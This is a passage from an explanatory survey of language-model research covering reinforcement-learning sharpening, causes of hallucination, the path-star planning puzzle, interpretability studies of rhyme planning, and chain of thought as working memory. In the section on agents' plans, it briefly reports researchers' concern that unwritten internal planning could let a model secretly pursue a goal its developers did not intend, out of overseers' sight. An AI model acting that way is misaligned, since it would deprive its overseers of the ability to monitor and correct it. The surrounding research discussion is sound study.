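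This result follows partly from the design, since if two models agree almost everywhere, replacing the tokens where they disagree will make one model's output close to the other's. But it took surprisingly few replacements. Accuracy also changed gradually as the number of replacements increased, so the gains didn't depend on any single token. The base model couldn't have made these improvements alone, because the procedure needed the trained model to find the positions and supply the tokens.

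### Whether reinforcement learning sharpens or adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making it more likely to do what it could already do, or also produces new behaviour. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposing findings. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when k is large, while Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones.

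A base model can catch up with a trained model if it gets many attempts. Suppose a problem requires five good choices and the base model makes each with a probability of 0.5. It solves the problem in 3% of attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model succeeds in 59% of attempts. Given 100 attempts, the base model has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Even pure sharpening can therefore be very valuable to an agent that gets only one attempt.

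Meng and colleagues' token counts support sharpening. At positions where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most probable tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The researchers add that these rare cases may still matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, had more of them.

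Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives a mathematical reason for sharpening. Just before computing the logits, the network represents each context as a vector, and the vectors for different contexts tend to point in similar directions. When they do, one part of each update after a rewarded answer raises the sampled token's logit more than any other, whatever the context. The model samples its likely tokens most often, so rewarding its own samples tends to make it more confident and its answers less varied.

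Clay and colleagues tested reward training on base models that almost never produce the desired output. They rewarded the models only for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B started at 0% and stayed there, because it never received a reward to learn from.

Even random rewards can sharpen a model, making its likely answers more likely. When Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics problems with random scores, its mathematics results improved. The model produced its likely answers more often, so those answers received more of the random rewards, and they were often right. The same training lowered OLMo 3's score on a test of school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

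Another of Clay and colleagues' experiments is evidence that training can produce new behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for the right final answer raised this to 10.2%, and training with a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Some of the successful answers combined steps differently from the researchers' own solution.

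This shows that partial credit can help a model learn something it rarely does. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour was new, because the model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts and the researchers built the reward around the known solution. When they trained the model beforehand to avoid the right answer, so that it started at 0%, it earned more partial credit over time but never got the final answer.

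Chess gives a cleaner test, because a program can check every move. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on human games, then on written-out analysis, and finally on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also made wrong moves more likely, and did so more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. This helps explain why accuracy on the first attempt kept rising while pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, hardly improved for the larger models.

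A 5% limit is a loose standard for discovering a move, since choosing at random among 30 legal moves would give each one about 3%. Still, a uniform increase in confidence would favour the moves that already ranked highest, so it can't explain a move rising from near the bottom.

The training method also affects how many problems a model can solve at all. In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) gave extra weight to tokens in correct answers that the same model would have assigned a lower probability if it had seen a solution. Given 16 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 10 problems at least once. It solved 12 after training with GRPO and 19 after training with the new method.

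The two sides disagree partly about what "new" means. A base model can in principle produce any text, so an answer can only be new in the sense that it was too rare to turn up in a practical number of attempts. Rewarding only final answers seems mostly to make a model reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. Giving partial credit can go further. Repeated rounds of training can too, because each round starts from answers that the previous one made more common. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show how much the leading companies' far larger training runs add.

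### Why models state false things confidently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute confident false statements to both pretraining and the way developers grade models afterwards. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining assumes that the training text contains no errors. A model still can't work out a person's birthday from other facts, because birthdays follow no pattern. Einstein's birthday may appear in the text thousands of times, and another person's only once, in an obituary. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear exactly once as a good estimate of how much is missing from the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues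 expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The cross-entropy loss explains why a model gives a birth date even when it hasn't learned the right one. Pages that begin "She was born on" continue with a date, so a model that hasn't learned which date gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability over all the plausible ones. If it gives 365 dates equal probability and draws one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid this error but would predict the training text badly.

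The argument extends to other kinds of error through a comparison with a yes/no test. The test uses the model's probabilities to decide which statements are true in an even mix of true and false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the model's own writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements would write false ones at least about 20% of the time. The bound includes small corrections, one of which depends on how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies.

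The errors in this proof come from fitting a distribution with too little information, not from writing one token at a time. A system that produced whole paragraphs at once would have the same problem if it were trained to match the same text.

Not every system has to make these errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never make one if it had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. Post-training could move a model towards this behaviour, but they argue that common tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

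"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. For example, the instructions could ask for an answer only above 90% confidence, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and 9 points taken off for a mistake. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 6 points on average, so "I don't know" would be the better choice. The mathematics of guessing is sound, but it doesn't measure how many of today's false statements come from grading that rewards guessing.

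Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", possibly in part because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Whether "next-token predictor" is a fair description

McGoldrick accepts that a post-trained model produces one token after another, but argues that calling it a next-token predictor describes only the form of that process. McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One is trained on a large collection of grandmasters' games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other is an ideal engine that has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor, since it isn't estimating what anyone would play.

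This describes the purpose of reinforcement learning well, but real models lie somewhere between the two programs. Unlike the ideal engine, which learns nothing from the grandmasters, a language model starts as a predictor of human text, and Meng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left most of its next-token distributions nearly unchanged. Shen and colleagues' chess models are a direct example of this mixture. They learned first from human games and later from puzzles, where they earned a reward only if every move was correct.

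McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, give evidence that the first stage leaves lasting traces. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple exercises with exactly one right answer. These are some of GPT-4's results:

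| Task | What varied | Accuracy, likely or common case | Accuracy, unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a letter-shift cipher | Likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | Version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |

The individual mistakes fit the same explanation. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It decoded a sentence written in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, the most common version of the cipher online. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has almost nothing to do with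 the original.

GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, but it didn't write out long reasoning before answering. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing. It did much better than GPT-4 on rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), although it used far more tokens for the second letters. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", and the model sorted more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

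The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could arise while the model writes its reasoning, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. Much stronger models have replaced o1-preview since 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to the effect's current size.

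*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found a similar pattern with fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Models exactly restored scrambled expressions 30.2% of the time when the expressions were common and 9.9% when they were rare. This is weaker evidence than the cipher results, because restoring an expression requires knowing it, and rare ones are harder for people too.

All these effects come from the text the models were trained on, and a system that wrote whole sentences at once could show them too. The term "next-token predictor" is therefore useful as a reminder of that training, but it misleads people who take it to mean that a model can only imitate. For someone using an agent, the main risk is a task that closely resembles a more common one. An agent told to shift letters by 12 places may do something closer to the more common request, and the result may still read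 well.

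## Whether models plan beyond the next token

The chain rule shows that a system that picks one token at a time could in principle reproduce planned text. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a growing belief that such a system is just an "improv artist", whereas people form and revise plans before acting on them. The chain rule doesn't show whether next-token training teaches a model to look ahead, or whether the models people use do so. Researchers have studied the first question with a puzzle about paths, and the second mostly with rhyming poems.

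### The path-star task

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle, called the path-star task, several paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example in which 4 is the start and 7 is the goal:

```
4 ─┬─ 8 ─── 2 ─── 7   (goal)
   ├─ 9 ─── 1 ─── 3
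   └─ 5 ── 10 ─── 6
```

The model receives this drawing only as a list of connections in random order (for example 5–10, 2–7, 4–9, 1–3, 4–8, 10–6, 8–2, 4–5, 9–1), followed by the start and the goal. It should write "4 8 2 7".

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards from the end, which is 7. The number before 7 is 2, the number before 2 is 8, and the number before 8 is 4, where the path starts, so the first step must be to 8. After that step, each number leads to only one other, so there are no more choices to make.

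Training uses teacher forcing, so the model predicts each step from the true path so far:

| True path shown | Next step | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Find out which path ends at 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Look up the connection that starts with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Look up the connection that starts with 2 |

Only the first prediction requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup in the other two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. A model learns the lookup quickly, and after that, training on the later steps doesn't help it learn how to choose a path.

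The first step is hard to learn on its own. The model has to chain several backward lookups before it writes anything, and if one of them is wrong, its answer is usually no better than a guess, so it gets no credit for a chain that is nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the length of the path. For example, ten candidate operations for each of four lookups would give 10,000 combinations.

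The researchers generated 200,000 training graphs for each graph shape, with labels drawn from 100 numbers. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so an unfamiliar size can't explain the failures. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and trained Mamba, a model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

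The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than guessing among the branches, with accuracy of about 50% for two branches and 20% for five. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then trained models to write the path backwards, as "7 2 8 4". Every step was a simple lookup, and even the models trained from scratch could solve the task. This shows that they could learn the individual lookups, but not that they could do all of them before writing the first token, as the forward version requires.

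Another experiment tested that more directly by replacing the true path in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict every step from the graph alone. Models usually failed to fit even the training data. By Frydenlund's count, the method worked in 5 of 15 settings, none with more than four branches. The steps near the goal became accurate first, which suggests that the model had learned to work backwards without being told to.

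Bachmann and Nagarajan expect the same problem in more complex tasks. They give the example, which they did not test, of training a model on novels that present a conflict, then a backstory, and then a resolution that depends on the backstory. Because the model is given the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, it may learn to work out endings without learning to choose a backstory that will lead to one.

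### What makes the puzzle hard

Other researchers have reproduced the failure, including in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). They disagree about how much can be inferred from it about planning.

Frydenlund first trained models to predict only the first step, so there was no later path to copy. The models still failed, because a single token of feedback per graph isn't enough to learn from, at least when the connections are shuffled. The shortcut therefore doesn't cause the failure by distracting the model. When Frydenlund kept each path's connections together and in order, and put the question before the graph, models solved the task in every trial with two to five branches. This version is much easier because the first step always appears the same distance before the goal in the list.

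A later paper by Frydenlund (2025), *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, shows that ordinary transformers can learn the shuffled version through teacher forcing if the training examples change slightly. Several changes worked on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some steps of the true path during training
- sometimes naming a point partway along the path as the goal
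- mixing paths of different lengths
- training on branching trees instead of simple paths

Frydenlund's explanation is that all of these give the model easier versions of the problem to learn from. In the example above, if the goal is 8, the first step is also 8. If the goal is 2, the model needs one backward lookup, and if the goal is 7, it needs two. The model can learn one lookup at a time instead of having to find the whole chain at once.

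Frydenlund also argues that choosing between the paths isn't the hard part. In one experiment, the model had to list each path's first point next to its last point before answering. This involves following every path, not choosing one, yet models learned the task in only 4 of 80 trials. They could often name the correct first point but couldn't connect it to the end of its path.

This is good evidence that the models struggled to rebuild a path from shuffled pieces. But following a chain of steps internally before acting is a large part of what people mean by looking ahead, so the result makes the concern about planning more specific without removing it.

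None of these changes kept working as the paths became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund's experiments also generated new graphs throughout training. With a fixed set of graphs, which is closer to the original set-up, naming points partway along the path worked in only 3 of 20 trials. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also describes the fixed set of 200,000 graphs as the harder test, and gives this as the reason two earlier fixes had weaker results.

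Some fixes train the model to predict more than the next token. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved star graphs with five branches of length five, while the models trained to predict several tokens at once failed. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) describes a different method of predicting later tokens, which let a fine-tuned GPT-2 solve several kinds of star graph.

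In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. In some examples of paths through graphs, they inserted a later part of the path before the first step, enclosed in special markers. On graphs with paths of length five, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with two branches and from 5% to 100% with twenty. The models reached 100% even when they wrote the path without first writing a later part of it.

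Longer paths were harder. With two branches of length ten, the best model stayed near 50% accuracy when it wrote the path directly, but reached 91% when it first wrote a later part of the path as a subgoal.

Next-token training can therefore fail to teach even a simple kind of lookahead, but it doesn't have to. Much depends on whether the training data includes easier versions of a problem. Ordinary text probably includes them more often than the original puzzle's training data did, since people write about both short and long chains of reasoning. But none of Frydenlund's changes kept working on larger graphs. That is a reason not to assume that a model will learn to look ahead just because the people who wrote its training text did.

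### Looking for a plan inside a model

Researchers must examine a trained model's internal computations to find out whether it plans ahead. Later passes can use the vectors computed for earlier tokens, so information about a word the model hasn't written yet could influence all the tokens leading up to it.

One way to look for information about later tokens is to train a probe, a simple program that predicts a later token from the model's vector at an earlier position. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the model may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes "0, 2, 4, 6" and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, although the model needs no plan to produce it.

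Researchers can show that a model uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to imitate calculations inside Haiku. This network uses 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any time.

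Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that responds mainly to text about rabbits, for example, gets the label "rabbit". Researchers can then weaken the feature, strengthen it, or activate it where it was inactive, and let the original model continue writing.

The second network is an imperfect copy, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Changing features in Haiku itself is therefore an important check on the method's findings.

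### The rabbit and the habit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "habit" instead. They had expected Haiku to write most of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

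The words before the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features made "like", which can introduce a comparison to a rabbit, more probable several words before the end of the line. With those features suppressed, Haiku wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", which needs no "like".

The researchers could also insert a word unrelated to the poem. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, Haiku originally wrote about a "peaceful night". When they activated a feature for "green" at the newline, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they activated one for "rabbit", it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

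In the carrot poem, changing the features worked only at the newline. This supports the idea that Haiku stored a plan there and used it at later tokens. These results would be hard to explain if Haiku chose each token without planning ahead.

It is less clear how often Haiku plans like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may have written the others without planning ahead, or their method may have missed the features. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because its parameters aren't public.

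### Planning as far as "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested open-weight models against an explicit definition of latent planning, which means planning inside the model without writing the plan down. Their definition has two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** an internal representation causes the model to write a particular word or idea at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

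A model can represent a word in advance and use that representation to write the word later, without the representation affecting the words in between. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be active at "Texas", and removing it might prevent the model from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" either way.

The paper's simplest test used five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to take the following word into account to choose correctly between "a" and "an".

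All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. This isn't evidence of planning, because "a" is more common and a model can do well by always choosing it, as the two smallest models did. Performance on "an" improved gradually in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

In another test, models read that there were 5 dogs and 4 had left, and had to continue after "Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they didn't use the answer early enough to choose the right verb and still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". A similar test with Spanish articles was less successful.

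Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features representing the planned word, such as "accountant", when the model was about to write the article before it. In cases the model had got right, they set these features to zero, which made the correct "an" less probable. In cases it had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more probable, while boosting random features didn't help. Zeroing or boosting the planned-word features had almost no effect when the correct article was "a".

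Much of the "accountant" feature's effect on the score of "an" is indirect, passing through other features that help choose the article. When the researchers changed the "accountant" feature while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker.

A sceptic could also say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found similar planning features in "is 1 dog", which is much harder to explain this way. Their evidence for planning in these cases is convincing, but the plans are very short, since the model is only taking account of a word just after the one it is choosing.

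### Little planning across a whole line

To test whether models can plan further ahead, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen-3 models complete them. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that match only in their vowels are also counted.

When the larger models began the second line, they mostly showed little sign of planning its ending. Near the end of the line, features that track line endings became active. These led the models to copy information about the sound of the first line's ending, which helped them choose a rhyming word.

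The researchers next intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The largest models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets the forward condition, since the change affected a word written much later.

The backward condition requires the middle of the line to prepare for the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without the change, then had the model supply a last word for each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce that rhyme in both cases. The words in the middle had often changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely.

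The larger models showed some planning over short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while models continued simple stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word. However, these features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

### Why the rhyme studies disagree

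*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. It reports tests of 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and describes planning as a universal mechanism that appears even in the smallest.

Their method was simpler than Hanna and Ameisen's. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they averaged its internal vectors separately over many lines with each rhyme. They then slightly enlarged the difference between the two averages and added it to the vector of a single token. When they did this at the last word of the first line, almost all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

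To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word without any indication that it should rhyme. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it. When a model was steered to a new rhyme, the lines it wrote led towards that rhyme in a similar way.

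This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so even a small contribution from the middle of the second line can show up. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line still steers the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide such a contribution.

The two sets of results are also more consistent with each other than their conclusions suggest. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme. For example, one model steered towards rhymes with "light" ended its line with "bathed in a golden light". In the model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, the components that carry the rhyme mattered mainly near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found some planning over short phrases but little over whole lines.

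Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "planning". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets an even stricter standard, under which the representation of a future word must influence every token leading up to it. Most of the open-weight models' couplets would probably not meet it.

Steering at the last word of the first line also doesn't prove that the model has made a plan there. The change may just make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in a different word. The model could then use that word to choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line, without having planned that line in advance.

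The newline is a better place to look for a planned rhyme, because it has no sound of its own. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) first used probes to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the newline in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, these probes worked clearly better than those at later positions in the line.

They then tested whether the models used this information. They ran each model on two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied the internal vectors at one token from the second version into the first. If the model used those vectors, it would now rhyme with "fear". In one successful case, it continued "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often copying vectors at each position produced the new rhyme in the largest models.

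| Model | Vectors copied at the last word | Vectors copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe could detect the rhyme at the newline in all three models, but only Gemma relied on it there. The other two still relied on the last word of the first line, and their newline vectors may contain the rhyme only because information carried over from that word. Using probes alone, a researcher could have concluded that all three models planned in the same way.

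These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each, but the difference between Gemma and the others is far too large to be sampling noise. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Gemma 2 9B, but not in most other models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that changing features at the newline had no effect in two even smaller models.

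Size alone doesn't explain where a model stores a rhyme. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, but it doesn't store the rhyme at the newline as Gemma does. Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning grows with size comes from a single family of models, and the differences between families remain unexplained.

### From couplets to an agent's plans

The rhyme experiments show that a model generating one token at a time can look ahead, but they don't show that models look far ahead or do so often. Rhymes are an unusually favourable case, because the poem's form determines roughly where the planned word will go. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes were no better at predicting the token eight places ahead than a guess based on how common each word is.

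An agent fixing a bug may need to follow a plan through hundreds of actions. It usually writes the plan out, for example as a list of steps, which stays in its context as tokens. The agent can then follow the fourth step without having kept it in a hidden representation since the start. A model's failure to plan a whole line of verse internally is therefore weak evidence that it can't carry out a long task.

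An agent can also recover from some wrong choices that would cause failure in the path-star task. If it opens the wrong file, it can read the contents and try another. Looking ahead matters more when the first action is hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

Training may affect how much models plan internally. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning on its own output, it would have to continue from its mistake, and the result might score worse. They did not test this. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, which suggests that post-training can increase planning.

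Planning that an agent doesn't write down would be harder for people to monitor. Hanna and Ameisen raise the possibility that a model could secretly work towards a goal its developers didn't intend. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but their largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and planning increased with size. Their experiments also began with a known word, such as "accountant", and traced what led to it. A hidden goal might never appear as a particular word. Researchers would first have to find an internal representation of some broader action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and then trace its causes.

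## How generated tokens shape the rest of an answer

Every token a model generates is both output for the reader and input to every later pass. The model can therefore use its own writing as working memory for calculations too long for one pass. For the same reason, one badly chosen token can change the rest of the answer.

### Writing as working memory

Suppose a model has to add 17, 48, 26, 39, 54 and 71. If it must answer at once, all the additions have to happen before it writes the first token of the total. If it can write out its working, it can go one step at a time:

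```
17 + 48 = 65
65 + 26 = 91
91 + 39 = 130
130 + 54 = 184
184 + 71 = 255
```

Each line needs only one addition. The model finds the last subtotal and the next number on the list, adds them and writes the result. Researchers use the term "chain of thought" for reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

The number of layers limits how much a model can compute in a single pass. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a network with 48 layers can do roughly 48 rounds of calculation in sequence, however long the question is. The software keeps the vectors from earlier passes, but a result that first appears in the top layer can reach the bottom layer of a later pass only as a token. A model that writes 500 tokens runs 500 passes, and each can build on the tokens written before it.

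A sum is an easy case because a network can work on several parts of it at once. The pairs 17 + 48, 26 + 39 and 54 + 71 give 65, 65 and 125 in one round, and two more rounds give 255. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that a single layer was enough to work out whether a sum is odd or even. They contrast this with tracking five objects that are repeatedly rearranged, such as cups that someone keeps swapping. The order of the swaps matters, and researchers widely believe that no fixed number of layers can handle sequences of every length. In the experiments, transformers needed only a few layers for such tasks when they used a chain of thought, but without it they needed a great many or failed.

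### What the theory proves

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of simple components can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input, without growing impractically large. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, notes that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in this class.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that the computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input. The middle column gives the rough scale, ignoring constant factors.

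| Growth in written steps | Steps for a 1,000-token input | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little more, and no concrete problem is known where it helps |
| Linear | 1,000 | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five cups |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
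| Any polynomial | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the table assume that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, and some also depend on widely believed conjectures about which problems are harder than others. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens, and the positive results assume an idealised form that gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest. These results also require a small change to how the network rescales its vectors. Like the chain-rule argument, the proofs don't show that training will find suitable parameters.

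Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar contrast for two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the proofs simple, they used whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. If TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer such problems directly at every length, unless its size grows impractically fast. A transformer of constant size can solve them by writing out the steps, and five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations.

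Feng and colleagues designed those networks by hand, but they also trained transformers on these two tasks and two others. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on enough worked solutions learned the tasks and could also solve longer problems than those in their training data.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, argues that much of this power comes from the loop and the training text, whatever kind of network is used. Malach studied linear predictors, which score each possible next token with a simple weighted sum over the context. Such a predictor can't tell in one step whether exactly one of two switches is on. With one written step it can:

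1. It writes 1 if both switches are on, and 0 otherwise.
2. It counts the switches that are on and subtracts twice the number it wrote. The result is 1 if exactly one switch is on, and 0 otherwise.

Malach proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of worked examples from which a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. In one experiment, a simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention learned from worked examples to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer.

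The theorem is a strong argument against the claim that a next-token predictor can't compute anything complicated. But it requires training text that spells out the intermediate steps, which is often impractical to obtain, so we can't infer much from it about what a model will learn from ordinary web pages.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model that could calculate in writing might still settle on its answer internally and write reasoning that has no effect on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they relate. A chain can be necessary for reaching the answer without meeting this standard, for example if the answer depends on the written calculation but the text leaves out why the model chose that method.

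Researchers can test whether a model needs its written intermediate steps by removing them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow a sequence of rearrangements with 60 possible results. Models that wrote the current arrangement after every step were always right, on sequences of up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Models trained to write down only some of the steps also did no better than guessing.

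They also let open-weight reasoning models finish their chains of thought on competition mathematics, then replaced the chains with filler and forced an immediate answer. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, an easier set, the accuracy of four models fell by 52 to 60 points. Those models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest solved the most. Empty chains and other replacement text gave similar results, so the strangeness of the filler probably wasn't the main cause of the drop.

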